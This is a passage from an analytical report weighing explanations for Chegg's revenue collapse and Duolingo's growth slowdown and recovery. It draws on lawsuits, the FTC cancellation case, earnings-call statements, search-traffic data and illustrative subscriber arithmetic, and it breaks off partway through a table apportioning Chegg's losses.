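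Chegg replied that it was "a learning platform and not a cheating platform" (Bloomberg Law's *Chegg Agrees to Settle Investor Growth Suit for $55 Million* (2024)). In March 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case, according to Saxena White, a law firm for the investors. Chegg agreed that autumn to settle for $55 million, and the court closed the case in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Chegg Investors Get Approval to Distribute Class Settlement Fund* (2025)).

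Because Chegg settled, no court decided how much of its growth came from cheating. A Delaware court dismissed another stockholder's suit over cheating for lack of supporting facts (Montgomery, 2024, *Chegg Directors, Auditor Beat Academic Cheating Lawsuit*). The lawsuits therefore add little to the findings of the exam studies. The $55 million settlement was large, about 9% of Chegg's 2024 revenue, but it was a single payment and didn't reduce sales.

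### Pearson, the universities and shared accounts

The textbook publisher Pearson sued Chegg in September 2021 for copying end-of-chapter questions from Pearson textbooks and selling the answers. Chegg advertised answers to questions in 9,000 textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pearson Sues Chegg for Selling Answers to Textbook Questions* (2021). Publishers Weekly reports that Pearson's lawyers claimed sales of answers brought in "the majority" of Chegg's $644 million revenue in 2020.

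This case could have reduced Chegg's revenue substantially if a court had ordered it to take down its answers to Pearson's books, especially if other publishers had then sued. No court did, and the two companies ended the case in December 2024 under a confidential agreement, recorded in the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2024). Chegg's worst year followed, which leaves some doubt about the case's effect, because outsiders can't rule out that Chegg agreed to remove some content. But when Chegg explained that year's losses to investors, it blamed AI Overviews and chatbots.

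Universities also acted against answer-sharing. In 2020 Texas A&M, Boston University and Georgia Tech investigated cheating in online exams, according to The College Post. Instructors could ask Chegg who had viewed a question, write new questions each term, or make students use a browser that blocks other websites. Britain and Australia have made it an offence to sell cheating services to students.

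These measures probably discouraged some exam use, but a return to supervised exams would have done far more. The foreign laws can't have mattered much, because customers outside the United States supplied only about 15% of revenue in 2025. Chegg still warns investors that colleges could block its site on campus networks. Widespread blocking could greatly reduce its sales, but Chegg presents this as a risk, not as a cause of its losses.

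Chegg also lists password sharing among its risks. Several students using one account may mean several lost subscriptions, so sharing could easily have kept revenue down. But sharing could only have made revenue fall if it had increased, and there is no sign that it did. Broemer and Recktenwald looked for accounts shared between students on their course and found none, though students could have been sharing with friends elsewhere.

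### Making it hard to cancel

The Federal Trade Commission accused Chegg in September 2025 of making subscriptions too hard to cancel. According to FTC lawyers, a Chegg Study subscriber had to find a small link on an inner account page, then go through a discount offer, an offer to pause the subscription, a compulsory survey and a list of benefits they would lose before they could cancel. The complaint also alleged that Chegg had charged nearly 200,000 people since October 2020 after they had asked to cancel.

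Chegg settled with the FTC for $7.5 million, which the agency said would fund refunds, and agreed to keep cancellation simple. Chegg told MT Newswires that it disagreed with the claims (*Chegg to Pay $7.5 Million to Settle FTC Claims*, 2025).

The settlement was equal to 2% of Chegg's 2025 revenue. The charges themselves were probably small too. If each of the 200,000 people paid for three unwanted months at $19.95, Chegg took about $12 million over nearly five years, or less than 1% of its revenue. (The three months are a guess.)

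The people who gave up before they finished cancelling could have been worth more. A Chegg vice-president wrote in early 2024 that the cancellation process had actually confused some customers it seemed to have persuaded to stay. This also weakens an argument based on Chegg's retention figures, because some of the subscribers who appeared loyal after ChatGPT arrived may have been trying to leave.

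Chegg removed many of the extra cancellation steps between July and September 2024, just before its losses accelerated, which makes this change a more plausible cause than the fine. If it had let many trapped customers leave, monthly retention should have dropped, but the retention Chegg reported for that quarter held up. Easier cancellation may have cost Chegg some revenue, but it doesn't look like a major cause of the collapse.

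### A plateau and a collapse

It is hard to blame Chegg's decline on the end of the pandemic, because revenue held up well when pandemic demand should have been disappearing. In 2022, with most campuses open again, revenue was only 1% below its peak. By the time of the large losses in 2024 and 2025, enrolment was growing, students had been back on campus for years, and the lawsuits were ending.

The size of the fall is also hard to explain this way. A company that loses a temporary boost should end up roughly where it would have been without it. Chegg was growing quickly before the pandemic, so that level was presumably above its 2019 revenue. Instead, its 2026 revenue is on course to be about half what it was in 2019.

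Someone who thinks Chegg was already failing would be partly right to say that the plateau hid a worse decline, since Busuu's revenue was filling a gap and sign-ups were weakening. But Chegg's students don't stay long, so a serious fall in sign-ups could not have stayed hidden through 2022 and 2023 and then caused the losses of 2025.

The pandemic explains why growth stopped in late 2021, why the shares halved the first time, and why Schultz was worried about new customers before ChatGPT existed. Comparing today's revenue with the 2021 peak overstates the damage from AI, because Chegg would probably have lost some of its 2021 customers anyway.

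The pandemic may also have left Chegg with customers who were unusually likely to switch to a chatbot. A student in a two-hour exam needs an answer quickly, and ChatGPT gives one in seconds. In Broemer and Recktenwald's course, Chegg's experts took more than half an hour to answer most of the questions, and some answers came after the exam had ended.

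## Competing explanations for Duolingo's slowdown

Duolingo's user growth fell throughout 2025, while growth in bookings held up until the middle of the year and then dropped. An explanation may therefore account for one slowdown but not the other. Commentators and the company have offered several: AI tools drew learners away, management deliberately gave up revenue, or the company damaged its reputation while running short of new people to reach.

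### Chatbots and translators as competitors

The most direct explanation is that people need the app less. Insider Monkey's *The Market Called Duolingo an AI Casualty. Its Users Just Said Otherwise* describes Duolingo as investors' favourite example of the idea that free AI tutoring makes a paid language app obsolete.

Chatbots can now hold a spoken conversation. When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, it showed ChatGPT interpreting aloud between an Italian speaker and an English speaker. A learner can ask ChatGPT to play a waiter in Madrid, speak slowly, and explain mistakes in English. Duolingo sells a similar feature, Video Call. Von Ahn has called it one of the main things that get people to buy a subscription, according to The Motley Fool's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Duolingo could therefore lose subscribers to a free substitute for Video Call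 even if everybody kept using the free lessons.

Chatbots can also write the lessons. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, an OpenAI presenter asked for a web app to help a partner learn French, and within minutes the model had built one with flashcards, a quiz and a small game. The demonstration showed how easy language exercises had become to produce, but it gave no evidence that people would keep using such an app.

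Google probably posed the more serious threat later that month, when it added a practice feature to Google Translate. People already use Translate to look up words, so they don't have to install anything new. The feature asks learners for their level and goal, then gives them listening and speaking exercises and tracks their daily progress. Google first tested it with English speakers learning Spanish or French and with speakers of Spanish, French and Portuguese learning English. The same update added live translation of conversations in more than 70 languages.

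It is hard to tell how many people study languages with these tools. The nearest thing to a measurement is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, and a little under 5% asked for translation. The tutoring category covers every subject, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a small part of that 10% would be a lot of language practice. Some of these people may be using ChatGPT alongside Duolingo rather than instead of it, for example to understand the French subjunctive after a confusing lesson.

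The evidence on translation and the demand for language skills is better. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compared local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translators' jobs grew more slowly in areas where people took up Google Translate faster, and so did job advertisements asking for languages such as Spanish, Chinese and German. So machine translation seems to weaken one reason for learning a language.

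But Duolingo grew very fast in the later years of that period, so weaker demand from American employers didn't stop people from using the app. Demand for formal courses is also a poor guide to demand for Duolingo. The Modern Language Association, a scholarly body, counted 16.6% fewer American college enrolments in languages other than English in 2021 than in 2016, yet Duolingo was growing rapidly by then. The American figures also leave out learners of English, who make up 80% of the world's language learners by von Ahn's estimate.

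### Is motivation the scarce thing?

Von Ahn answered both threats on the November 2025 results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). On translation, he said Google had demonstrated simultaneous translation at its developer conference every year for a decade, while interest in learning languages had grown. He described two large groups of Duolingo users. He said hobbyists don't mind that a machine can do it better, just as millions of people still learn chess even though computers play it better. People learning English, he said, want to speak it themselves rather than hold out a phone in every conversation.

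On ChatGPT, he made the company's usual argument that staying motivated is the hard part of learning a language. He added that a chatbot will teach a few words on request but has no multi-year curriculum.

The hobby argument is convincing. The argument from ten years of Google conferences is much weaker, because a tool can be a poor substitute for years and then become a good one, as Chegg's staff found when GPT-4 arrived. Good translation also gives people who learn English for work more reason to stop than von Ahn allowed, since some of them need English only because an employer or a customer requires it. Still, von Ahn reported that Duolingo was growing fastest in regions where people mostly learn English. If translation were discouraging people from learning languages, these learners should have been among the first to quit.

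A trial in Nigeria gives some support to the point about motivation. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested an after-school programme in Benin City in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for six weeks. On a final test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. Those who attended more sessions gained more. So a chatbot can help people learn English, but the programme also gave students a timetable, a teacher in the room and classmates to work with, which somebody practising alone with ChatGPT doesn't have.

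Duolingo's experience with maths shows a limit to the argument. Von Ahn told investors in August 2026 that he had expected to get the average person addicted to learning maths, and that he "was wrong". The company now aims its maths course mainly at schoolchildren, who have to learn maths anyway. The course used the same reminders and streaks that work for Spanish, so these seem to strengthen a wish to learn more than they create one. If translation or chatbots weakened people's wish to learn a language, Duolingo's skill at building habits might not make up for that.

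Retention is the best evidence that users have not left Duolingo en masse for chatbots. Matt Skaruppa, then the finance chief, said in November 2025 that retention across the app was strong and had not really changed, and retention has since reached a record. As with Chegg, though, retention figures exclude people who never joined and may have gone straight to ChatGPT.

### Giving up revenue to gain users

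Duolingo's management says sales slowed because it chose to earn less from each user for a while. In the *Shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025), von Ahn divided the company's work into earning more from users, adding users, and teaching better. Changes that persuade more people to subscribe bring in money at once. New users take longer to bring in money, and better teaching takes longest because it first has to make people stay or recommend the app. During the third quarter, the company moved effort from the first kind of work to the other two, so it lost revenue immediately and would get any benefit later.

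Von Ahn gave investors an invented example of how this works. Free users have 25 units of energy a day and spend one on each exercise. If Duolingo tested giving them 24, more people would run out and pay to continue, so bookings would rise. But some would be annoyed and stop coming, so the number of daily users would fall. Duolingo had always had to make such judgements, but von Ahn said that after the change it would turn down the 24-unit version even if it brought in quite a lot of money.

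The effect began to show in September 2025. According to Skaruppa, slightly fewer free users were converting to paid plans than before, though conversion was still higher than a year earlier. The policy became stricter in 2026. AllMind AI's *DUOL Q4 2025 Earnings Call* describes Duolingo as "prioritizing growing the size of the pie" over the share of users who pay. Von Ahn later described early 2026 as a pause, when staff were told not to introduce anything that made money at the expense of user growth. He said the company had been doing "a number of things" of that kind.

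Putting growth first explains why Duolingo's bookings suffered, but it doesn't obviously explain by how much. In February 2026 von Ahn estimated that the strategy would cost the company $50 million in subscriptions, TribLive reported. Bookings grew 33% in 2025, to $1,158 million, and the company forecast growth of about 11% for 2026, which comes to roughly $1,286 million. Adding back the $50 million would raise 2026 growth only to about 15%.

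By von Ahn's estimate, the deliberate sacrifice accounts for about 4 percentage points of the expected 22-point fall in growth. That could be too low, since it is hard to estimate the effect of every experiment a company decides against, but even doubling it would leave most of the drop unexplained. Slower user growth during 2025 is an obvious candidate for the rest, because many of the people who didn't join that year would have been subscribing in 2026.

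### Did pressure to pay drive users away?

The change of priorities can't have caused the slowdown in user growth, which was well under way when investors heard about the new policy on 5 November 2025. PYMNTS's *Duolingo Bets on User Growth to Outpace AI Disruption* notes that daily users had grown by at least 40% in every quarter from spring 2022 to spring 2025. Growth then slipped to 36% in the third quarter of 2025, and von Ahn put it at about 30% for both September and October.

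Duolingo's management attributes the slowdown to the company's earlier choices. CX Dive reports that von Ahn believes making the free app more irritating was the fastest way to raise revenue but held back growth in daily users. The recovery in 2026, after Duolingo stopped adding friction, fits this explanation well.

Von Ahn's earlier statements fit this explanation less well. The energy system, which Duolingo introduced in stages during 2025, is the clearest example of new friction, but in November 2025 von Ahn said it had done exactly what the company wanted, raising both bookings and daily users.

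Both statements could be true, because of how Duolingo measures the effect of a change. Its experiments capture effects on participants well, but word of mouth badly. If the new version annoys a user, who then stops recommending the app, the experiment doesn't count the friends who never hear of it as a loss. Duolingo relies on recommendations for most of its growth, so a long run of changes that tested well could still have slowed that growth. This is a guess, but it would explain why managers saw the problem only afterwards.

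If Duolingo's growth was slipping for other reasons, management would still want investors to believe that it had chosen to slow down. Management's choice was also tied to AI. In its February 2026 results announcement, Duolingo (2026) justified putting users first by saying that AI was "fundamentally reshaping how people learn". Von Ahn presented this as an opportunity to build an app that teaches as well as a human tutor. A company worried about chatbots might well have made the same choice, since a larger base of loyal free users is a good defence against them.

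### The "AI-first" memo

In the "AI-first" memo of April 2025, von Ahn told staff that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Managers would consider how people used AI when hiring and evaluating them, and a team would get new staff only if it couldn't automate more of its work.

Many angry users filled the comments under Duolingo's videos with complaints about lost jobs and AI-generated lessons, and some posted that they were deleting the app and giving up streaks they had kept for years. In May the company temporarily removed its own posts from its main TikTok and Instagram accounts. Von Ahn then wrote that he did not see AI as replacing Duolingo's employees, and later said the memo had lacked context.

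The reports of deleted apps and abandoned streaks are anecdotes. People who leave in protest are more likely to comment than people who stay, so a very small share of Duolingo's nearly 50 million daily users can produce many angry comments. A large boycott should have reduced retention, but Skaruppa reported no real change in it.

The backlash had a measurable but indirect effect on Duolingo. The company had built much of its fame on posts it calls "unhinged", absurd and slightly menacing videos of its owl mascot. After the memo, it stopped making them on its English-language accounts and tried to rebuild goodwill with gentler material, which spread less widely. *Duolingo Stock (DUOL)*, from the investor site Value the Markets, ties the quieter social media directly to anger over AI replacing contractors. Von Ahn told investors in August 2025 that user growth had come in at 40%, the bottom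 of the company's forecast range, because of the reaction to the memo. In November, Duolingo again partly blamed slower growth on the shortage of unhinged posts.

A comparison between regions supports this. Duolingo never stopped its unhinged posts in Asia, and Asia was its fastest-growing region, while growth in the United States was slower than elsewhere. But Asia differed in other ways. Duolingo had reached fewer people there to begin with, and in the third quarter of 2025 it ran a promotion with the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which sold more than 10 million Duolingo-branded drinks in two weeks.

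A bigger problem for this explanation is that user growth kept slowing after Duolingo went back to unhinged posts in autumn 2025 and regained much of its lost audience within weeks. Growth fell to 30% in the fourth quarter and 21% in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figure is lower partly because it is measured against the period of the "Dead Duo" campaign a year earlier, but the fourth-quarter figure isn't affected by that. The memo and the quiet months after it probably took a few percentage points off growth in the middle of 2025, but they can't explain most of a slowdown that deepened after the posts came back.

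### A market already reached

Growth rates also fall as a company gets bigger, because the same increase in users is a smaller percentage of a larger base. Duolingo had 13.6 million more daily users in the fourth quarter of 2024 than a year before, an increase of 51%. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it had 12.2 million more, an increase of only 30%. Much of the fall in the growth rate during 2025 therefore came from the larger base. The yearly increase itself dropped further in early 2026, to 9.9 million.

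Saturation is the stronger claim that most people who might want the app have already tried it. Growth in monthly users gives this some support, having fallen from 20% a year in the third quarter of 2025 to 6% in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the growth in daily users in that latest quarter therefore came from people using the app more often, which can't increase for ever. The United States, where Duolingo has been famous longest, was also one of its slower-growing markets.

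It is hard to believe that the whole world is saturated. Duolingo estimates that about two billion people are learning a language, and around 140 million use the app in a given month. China was already its second-largest country by daily users in 2025, and von Ahn expects it to become the largest within a year or two. He says that China also brings in about as much money for its size as France does, which matters because growth in poorer countries might otherwise add many users and little revenue. (His words were that it "monetizes about as well as France", without a figure.)

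The more realistic version of the argument is that Duolingo had run through the people who were easy to reach in rich English-speaking countries. People who have seen its funny videos for years without installing the app probably need more than another video to persuade them. But US growth in 2026 counts against even this version. Von Ahn said in August that it had increased "quite a bit" in the latest quarter, and Munson said that the rate at which new users arrived had improved in almost every region.

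### What brought users back in 2026

Year-over-year user growth rose from 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 29% in the third, partly because the comparison quarters changed. Dead Duo had lifted the first quarter of 2025, and the memo affected the next two. A two-year comparison avoids most of this problem. Duolingo had 80% more daily users in the first quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, 72% more in the second and 74% more in the third. By that measure, growth stopped slowing in the summer and picked up only a little. The third quarter was still strong, as Duolingo added 6.2 million daily users between the second and third quarters, compared with 2.8 million a year before.

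Duolingo credits a better app above all. It can show that more people now come back each day, and von Ahn says the improvement appears in every region and among all types of users. He can't say which change was responsible, because the company releases a new version every week with around 350 changes. That is believable, but it makes the claim hard to check. Sanders does report that by the autumn Duolingo was running about 90% more experiments than a year earlier, with about 10% more staff.

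Duolingo's longer free trial probably raised both revenue and user numbers. The trial used to last seven days and now lasts a month for most people who take one. During the trial, the app shows no advertisements and sets no energy limit, so people use it more. Some of the extra daily users in 2026 are therefore on free trials, and part of the increase will be lost if they stop using the app when their trials end.

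Streak Revival gave a temporary lift in June, so Subscription Insider warns against treating the second quarter's 23% as Duolingo's underlying growth rate. Von Ahn said in August that the returning learners were staying longer than people who come back usually do, but only about two months had passed since the event, which is early to judge whether they have formed a habit. The two game partnerships, which involved no payment, also brought in people who would not have come otherwise. Duolingo expects to run such promotions only a couple of times a year.

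Marketing may have mattered more than the company's emphasis on the product suggests. Von Ahn says he used to be "massively allergic" to performance marketing, which means buying advertisements and judging them by how many customers each brings in. Excluding staff costs, Duolingo now spends about 60% of its marketing budget of a little over $100 million on paid marketing. It also works with hundreds of online creators, who generate around two thirds of its social media views in China, Indonesia and India.

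By a rough calculation, this is enough money to make a difference. If user growth had stayed at 21%, Duolingo would have had about 61.1 million daily users in the third quarter instead of 64.9 million, so the faster growth added 3.8 million. Suppose gaining one lasting daily user costs $15 in advertising, an invented figure. Then $60 million would buy 4 million users, slightly more than the whole improvement. Paid marketing probably supplied considerably fewer, because Duolingo was already spending some of this money the year before and the true price could be much higher. But nobody outside the company can rule out that it supplied a large share. Duolingo says the vast majority of its growth is still organic, meaning unpaid, but that could be true of its growth overall and less true of the recent increase.

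Duolingo has also set aside money for a staff bonus that pays out if daily users grow by at least 25% in the fourth quarter. The growth is still real, but the target gives staff a reason to run promotions that bring people in before the end of December, whether or not they stay.

### Chess players and language learners

Some of the growth in daily users came from chess. Duolingo doesn't publish how many chess players also study a language, but the effect of chess on the total lies between two extremes. If every chess player also studied a language every day, chess would add no users, and the growth in language learners would be about the same as the published growth. If no chess player studied anything else, all of them would have to be subtracted from the total.

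Chess had about 7 million daily users in February 2026 and none a year earlier. Subtracting all 7 million from the first-quarter total leaves 49.5 million other users, 6% more than in the first quarter of 2025. By November chess had reached 10 million. A year earlier, von Ahn had said only that it had "millions". If it had 2 million then, the number of other users rose 13%, from 48.5 million to 54.9 million.

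| | Growth if every chess player also studies a language | Growth if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 21% | 6% |
| Q3 2026 | 29% | about 13% |

The true figure must lie between the two columns. Growth improved by a similar amount in both, so chess doesn't seem to have caused the recovery, but it may well have hidden how weak the language business was in early 2026. Growth of 6% in language learners would have been very slow for a company used to 50%, and monthly users were also growing by 6%.

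### What the recovery rules out

The recovery is strong evidence against the idea that Duolingo was starting to collapse as Chegg had. Chatbots got better and cheaper throughout 2026, and live translation spread. If these tools had been taking Duolingo's users, it should have lost them faster. Instead, more people came to Duolingo, they returned more often, and growth rose in eight of its ten largest countries. A few promotions are unlikely to have produced such a broad improvement.

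It also rules out lasting damage from the memo large enough to matter to the business, as well as the strict form of saturation, since people who had already heard of Duolingo many times could evidently still be persuaded to use it or come back.

AI tools may still have slowed Duolingo's growth, despite the recovery. The company was spending more on marketing, offering longer free trials and trying not to annoy its free users, all of which could have made up for learners lost to chatbots. Growth might have been faster without the competition, but the figures are also consistent with chatbots having had no effect.

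A rise in free users also doesn't rule out the most plausible form of the AI argument, which concerns paying users. A keen learner who wants to practise conversation is more likely than most to subscribe, and might also be more likely to practise Spanish with ChatGPT every week. That learner could cancel the subscription but keep doing a five-minute daily lesson, and Duolingo's count of daily users wouldn't change. Bookings per daily user fell in 2026, which is consistent with this explanation. But they would also fall if management stopped pressing people to pay, which it did, or if new users needed time to decide whether to subscribe.

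Duolingo could separate these possibilities by following groups of users who joined at different times and comparing how many had subscribed after a year. If recent joiners in countries where chatbots are popular were less likely to subscribe than earlier ones, even after seeing the same prompts and prices, that would suggest people were using chatbots instead. Subscription Insider notes that the company's second-quarter results did not include conversion rates, a breakdown of subscribers by plan or country, or the number of people on extended trials.

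## What the dates and the subscriber arithmetic show

The three explanations for Chegg's fall (the end of the pandemic, free chatbots and Google's AI answers) each imply that the trouble began at a particular time. They also differ on whether Chegg should have lost visitors, sign-ups or existing subscribers. Chegg has published enough data to check some of these predictions.

| Date | Event | Explanation that predicts a break | What happened at Chegg |
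|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Students return to campus | End of the pandemic | Growth stopped |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Chatbots | No noticeable effect before March |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Chatbots | Sign-ups fell, then stabilised |
| May 2024 | Google launches AI Overviews; OpenAI gives free users GPT-4o | Chatbots and Google | Losses began to accelerate over the following months |
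| August 2024 | Wide release of AI Overviews, by Chegg's dating | Google | Losses kept accelerating |

The end of the pandemic fits the first date well, but most of the extra customers stayed for a while. In August 2023, Chegg (2023) told investors that it had gained about 3.2 million new accounts a year before Covid and 5.8 million at the peak, and was still gaining more than 5 million. After two school years back on campus, it had therefore lost less than a third of the increase. (Rosensweig didn't say which products these figures covered, and acquisitions may have raised the later ones.)

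The graduation of students who started college during the pandemic couldn't have halved Chegg's business unless younger students were much less interested in Chegg, and that would need its own explanation. Each graduating class is only about a quarter of a four-year college, and a new class replaces it. Graduation is still a better version of the pandemic explanation, because the dates fit. Students who started in autumn 2020 typically graduated in spring 2024, just before the losses accelerated, and in early 2024 Schultz was still blaming the lack of subscriber growth partly on the pandemic expansion working its way through.

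The chatbot explanation fits the evidence best in March 2023. Before then, sign-ups seem to have been weak but not collapsing. Chegg reported "significant improvements" in new subscriber growth in the second half of 2022, which seems to conflict with Schultz's email that November about reigniting subscriber acquisition. Both could be true if sign-ups were still falling, but more slowly. Sign-ups then dropped in spring 2023, a year before AI Overviews launched.

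That drop didn't keep getting worse, though. Rosensweig said in August 2023 that the decline in new accounts had been "pretty substantial" but was shrinking every month. Chegg's *CHGG Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) reported that new accounts had stabilised, and by the first quarter of 2024 Schultz was describing a return to growth in new US customers for Chegg Study. Managers had good reason to sound reassuring after the share price halved, but the revenue figures partly support them. Revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was 7% lower than a year earlier, the same rate of decline as in 2023 as a whole. If students had simply been replacing Chegg as they discovered ChatGPT, the losses should have been growing by then.

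May 2024 is much less helpful for distinguishing the two AI explanations, because both predict a break then. Google launched AI Overviews that month, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, just as OpenAI made a much better chatbot available for free. Students returned from their summer break to both changes at once, in the weeks when Chegg gains most of its customers. Rosensweig had said the previous year that sign-ups increase several-fold from mid-August and peak in the first ten days of September.

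Chegg's revenue by half-year shows what followed. Some of these figures are calculated from the percentage changes Chegg reported. The last figure, for the first half of 2026, adds the midpoint of Chegg's first-quarter forecast, $61 million, to the $51.8 million it reported for the second quarter.

| Half-year | Revenue, $ million | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | about 338 | −9% |
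| July–December 2024 | about 280 | −19% |
| January–June 2025 | about 227 | −33% |
| July–December 2025 | about 150 | −46% |
| January–June 2026 | about 113 | −50% |

The acceleration in losses is strong evidence against a fading pandemic boost, which should have produced smaller losses over time. It fits very well with Google's AI answers being the cause. It also fits with chatbots having become good enough at harder subjects, so we can't distinguish between these two explanations from the dates alone.

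### How lost sign-ups become lost subscribers

The number of subscribers depends on how many stay and how many join:

subscribers now = last period's subscribers × retention + visitors × conversion

Suppose that each month Chegg keeps 80% of its subscribers and signs up 600,000 people. These figures are illustrative, though 80% retention implies an average stay of five months, which is what Rosensweig reported in early 2023. With 3 million subscribers, Chegg loses 600,000 a month and replaces them all, so the total stays at 3 million.

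If visits halve and conversion stays the same, sign-ups fall to 0.3 million a month. Chegg still has most of its old subscribers, so the total falls gradually towards 1.5 million. The same happens if conversion halves instead of visits. In the last column, sign-ups stay at 0.6 million but monthly retention drops to 60%, which leads to the same final total.

| Months after the change | Subscribers if visits or conversion halve | Subscribers if retention drops to 60% |
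|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 2.70 million | 2.40 million |
| 3 | 2.27 million | 1.82 million |
| 6 | 1.89 million | 1.57 million |
| 12 | 1.60 million | 1.50 million |

A wave of cancellations lowers the subscriber count quickly, while a drop in sign-ups takes most of a year to have its full effect. Two of Chegg's finance chiefs have used similar reasoning. In August 2023, Andy Brown explained a low subscriber count by saying that many of the quarter's renewals came from earlier periods, when new subscribers had been falling faster. His successor, David Longo, told analysts in early 2024 that revenue depends on how many subscribers Chegg has at the start of a quarter and how many it adds, and that Chegg was starting the second quarter with fewer subscribers than a year before.

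The lag makes it harder to date the cause of a loss. Weak sign-ups in September reduce revenue through the winter, so the 33% fall in early 2025 partly reflects students who did not sign up in autumn 2024.

### New customers or cancellations?

Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, Chegg's quarterly subscriber count fell 46%, from 4.8 million to 2.6 million, and its revenue fell 43%. Quarterly revenue per subscriber rose from about $38 to $40, but this includes revenue from job training, which held up better than homework help, so the small rise means little. Revenue fell because Chegg lost subscribers, and lower prices contributed very little.

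For cancellations to have caused that loss on their own, retention would have had to get dramatically worse. In the illustrative model, with sign-ups unchanged, it would have to fall from 80% a month to about 63%. Chegg has repeatedly reported the opposite:

| Results for | New customers or conversion | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | ChatGPT slowing growth in new customers | "Very strong" |
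| Q2 2023 | New accounts falling, but less each month | Fewer cancellations, more renewals |
| Q3 2023 | New accounts stabilised | Up |
| Q1 2024 | New US customers for Chegg Study growing again | Up more than 1 percentage point on a year earlier |
| Q3 2024 | Satisfaction guarantee raising conversion | Up 0.3 percentage points |
| Q4 2025 | Visitors "convert well" | Highest Rosensweig had seen |

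In the example above, raising monthly retention from 80% to 81% would eventually lift subscribers from 3 million to about 3.16 million. That gain is far too small to make up for a large loss of sign-ups, which is why Chegg could truthfully report better retention while its business shrank.

There is some reason to doubt the early retention figures. The FTC complaint alleges that in February 2023 a Chegg director proposed new ways to reduce cancellations, and that in April Schultz was worried about cancellation rates. The director replied that Chegg was adding a page to the cancellation process to show students what they would lose. Weeks later, Chegg (2023) told investors that its retention was very strong. Some of the improvement later that year may therefore have come from customers who wanted to leave but found it hard to cancel.

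That could plausibly hide a few percentage points, but probably not 17, especially after Chegg simplified the process in 2024. So nearly all of the loss must have come from people who didn't sign up, including former subscribers who didn't come back after a break.

The evidence is thinner on whether Chegg had fewer visitors or fewer of them were willing to pay, because Chegg has described conversion without giving a rate. But its traffic figures suggest that fewer visits could explain the decline even if conversion didn't fall. In Chegg's *CHGG Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Rosensweig said that traffic from Google had dropped by 50%, close to the 49% fall in non-subscriber visits that Chegg had reported for January. If visits halve and nothing else changes, the model above predicts 37% fewer subscribers after six months and 47% fewer after a year. Chegg's revenue was down 33% in the first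 half of 2025 and 46% in the second.

Such a simple model shouldn't be expected to match this closely, because visits fell gradually and Google wasn't Chegg's only source of visitors. Still, the loss of visitors was large enough to account for roughly all of the 2025 fall in subscribers, even if conversion and retention didn't drop.

If visits had halved once and then held steady, Chegg's revenue should have been levelling off by the middle of 2026, but it halved again. Visits may have kept falling because chatbots improved and Google's answers took more clicks. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) estimates that the click loss on affected searches rose from 34.5% to 58%, which would remove over a third of the clicks that were left after the earlier loss.

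Chegg's own decisions probably contributed too. Rosensweig told investors in November 2025 that "all of our growth resources" would go into job training rather than the old business, and three months later the company was testing prices on its homework products to raise more cash from them. A business run this way is likely to shrink faster, so not all of the 2026 decline is new damage from AI.

### Fewer searches or fewer clicks

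The main difficulty is that a fall in visits fits both AI explanations, because Chegg loses a visit whether a student goes straight to ChatGPT or reads Google's answer without clicking through to its site.

Two numbers could tell the two kinds of student apart. An *impression* is one appearance of a site's link in someone's search results, and the *click rate* is the share of impressions that lead to a click:

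visits from Google = impressions × click rate

With invented figures, the two explanations look like this:

| | Impressions | Click rate | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 4% | 4 million |
| Students search less | 50 million | 4% | 2 million |
| Students search but don't click | 100 million | 2% | 2 million |

Google gives website owners both numbers through a free tool called Search Console, so Chegg almost certainly has them. No public source seems to give them for Chegg. Its complaint against Google alleged that AI Overviews and featured snippets "generate lower click-through rates", according to Fortune (2025), but that is a claim about how search pages work, not a measurement of Chegg's pages. (Featured snippets are passages from websites that Google displays above the links, and they are older than AI Overviews.)

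The nearest substitute is data that the investor Tunguz took from Semrush, a service that estimates websites' search performance. Chegg's monthly visits from search had fallen 34%, from 5.6 million to 3.7 million. The number of search phrases for which it appeared in Google's results had fallen 68%, from 11.1 million to 3.5 million. Tunguz concludes that Google's AI was intercepting the traffic from millions of student searches.

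The second figure doesn't really support that conclusion. It counts the different search phrases that bring up a Chegg link, not how many people typed them. A phrase should still count if an AI answer appears above the link, because the link is still on the page, or if half as many students type it. The 68% fall suggests that Google had stopped showing Chegg's pages prominently, or at all, for many searches. Semrush could also have changed what it tracks.

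If Google really was ranking Chegg lower, the lower rankings, rather than AI Overviews, could have reduced Chegg's visits. Visits fell only half as much as the number of phrases, so the lost phrases must have brought fewer visits than average. Even the visit figures are uncertain, because services like Semrush generally estimate them from a site's position in the results and typical click rates, and can easily miss a change in how often people click.

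Real impression data would help a great deal but wouldn't settle everything. A drop in impressions could mean that students had moved to ChatGPT or that Google had demoted Chegg, so interpreting it would also require Chegg's rankings and data on how often people searched for the same problems. AI Overviews may also change students' habits. Someone who gets good answers from them all autumn may stop searching for Chegg by name in the spring, and someone dissatisfied with one may open ChatGPT before scrolling down to the links.

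### How much of the fall can be assigned

Chegg's annual revenue fell by about $513 million, from $776 million in 2021 to roughly $263 million in the twelve months to June 2026. The timing of the decline limits how much of it each explanation can account for.

| When annual revenue was lost | Amount | Share of the total fall | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2022 | $9 million | 2% | End of the pandemic |
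| 2023 to mid-2024 | about $83 million | 16% | End of the pandemic, chatbots |
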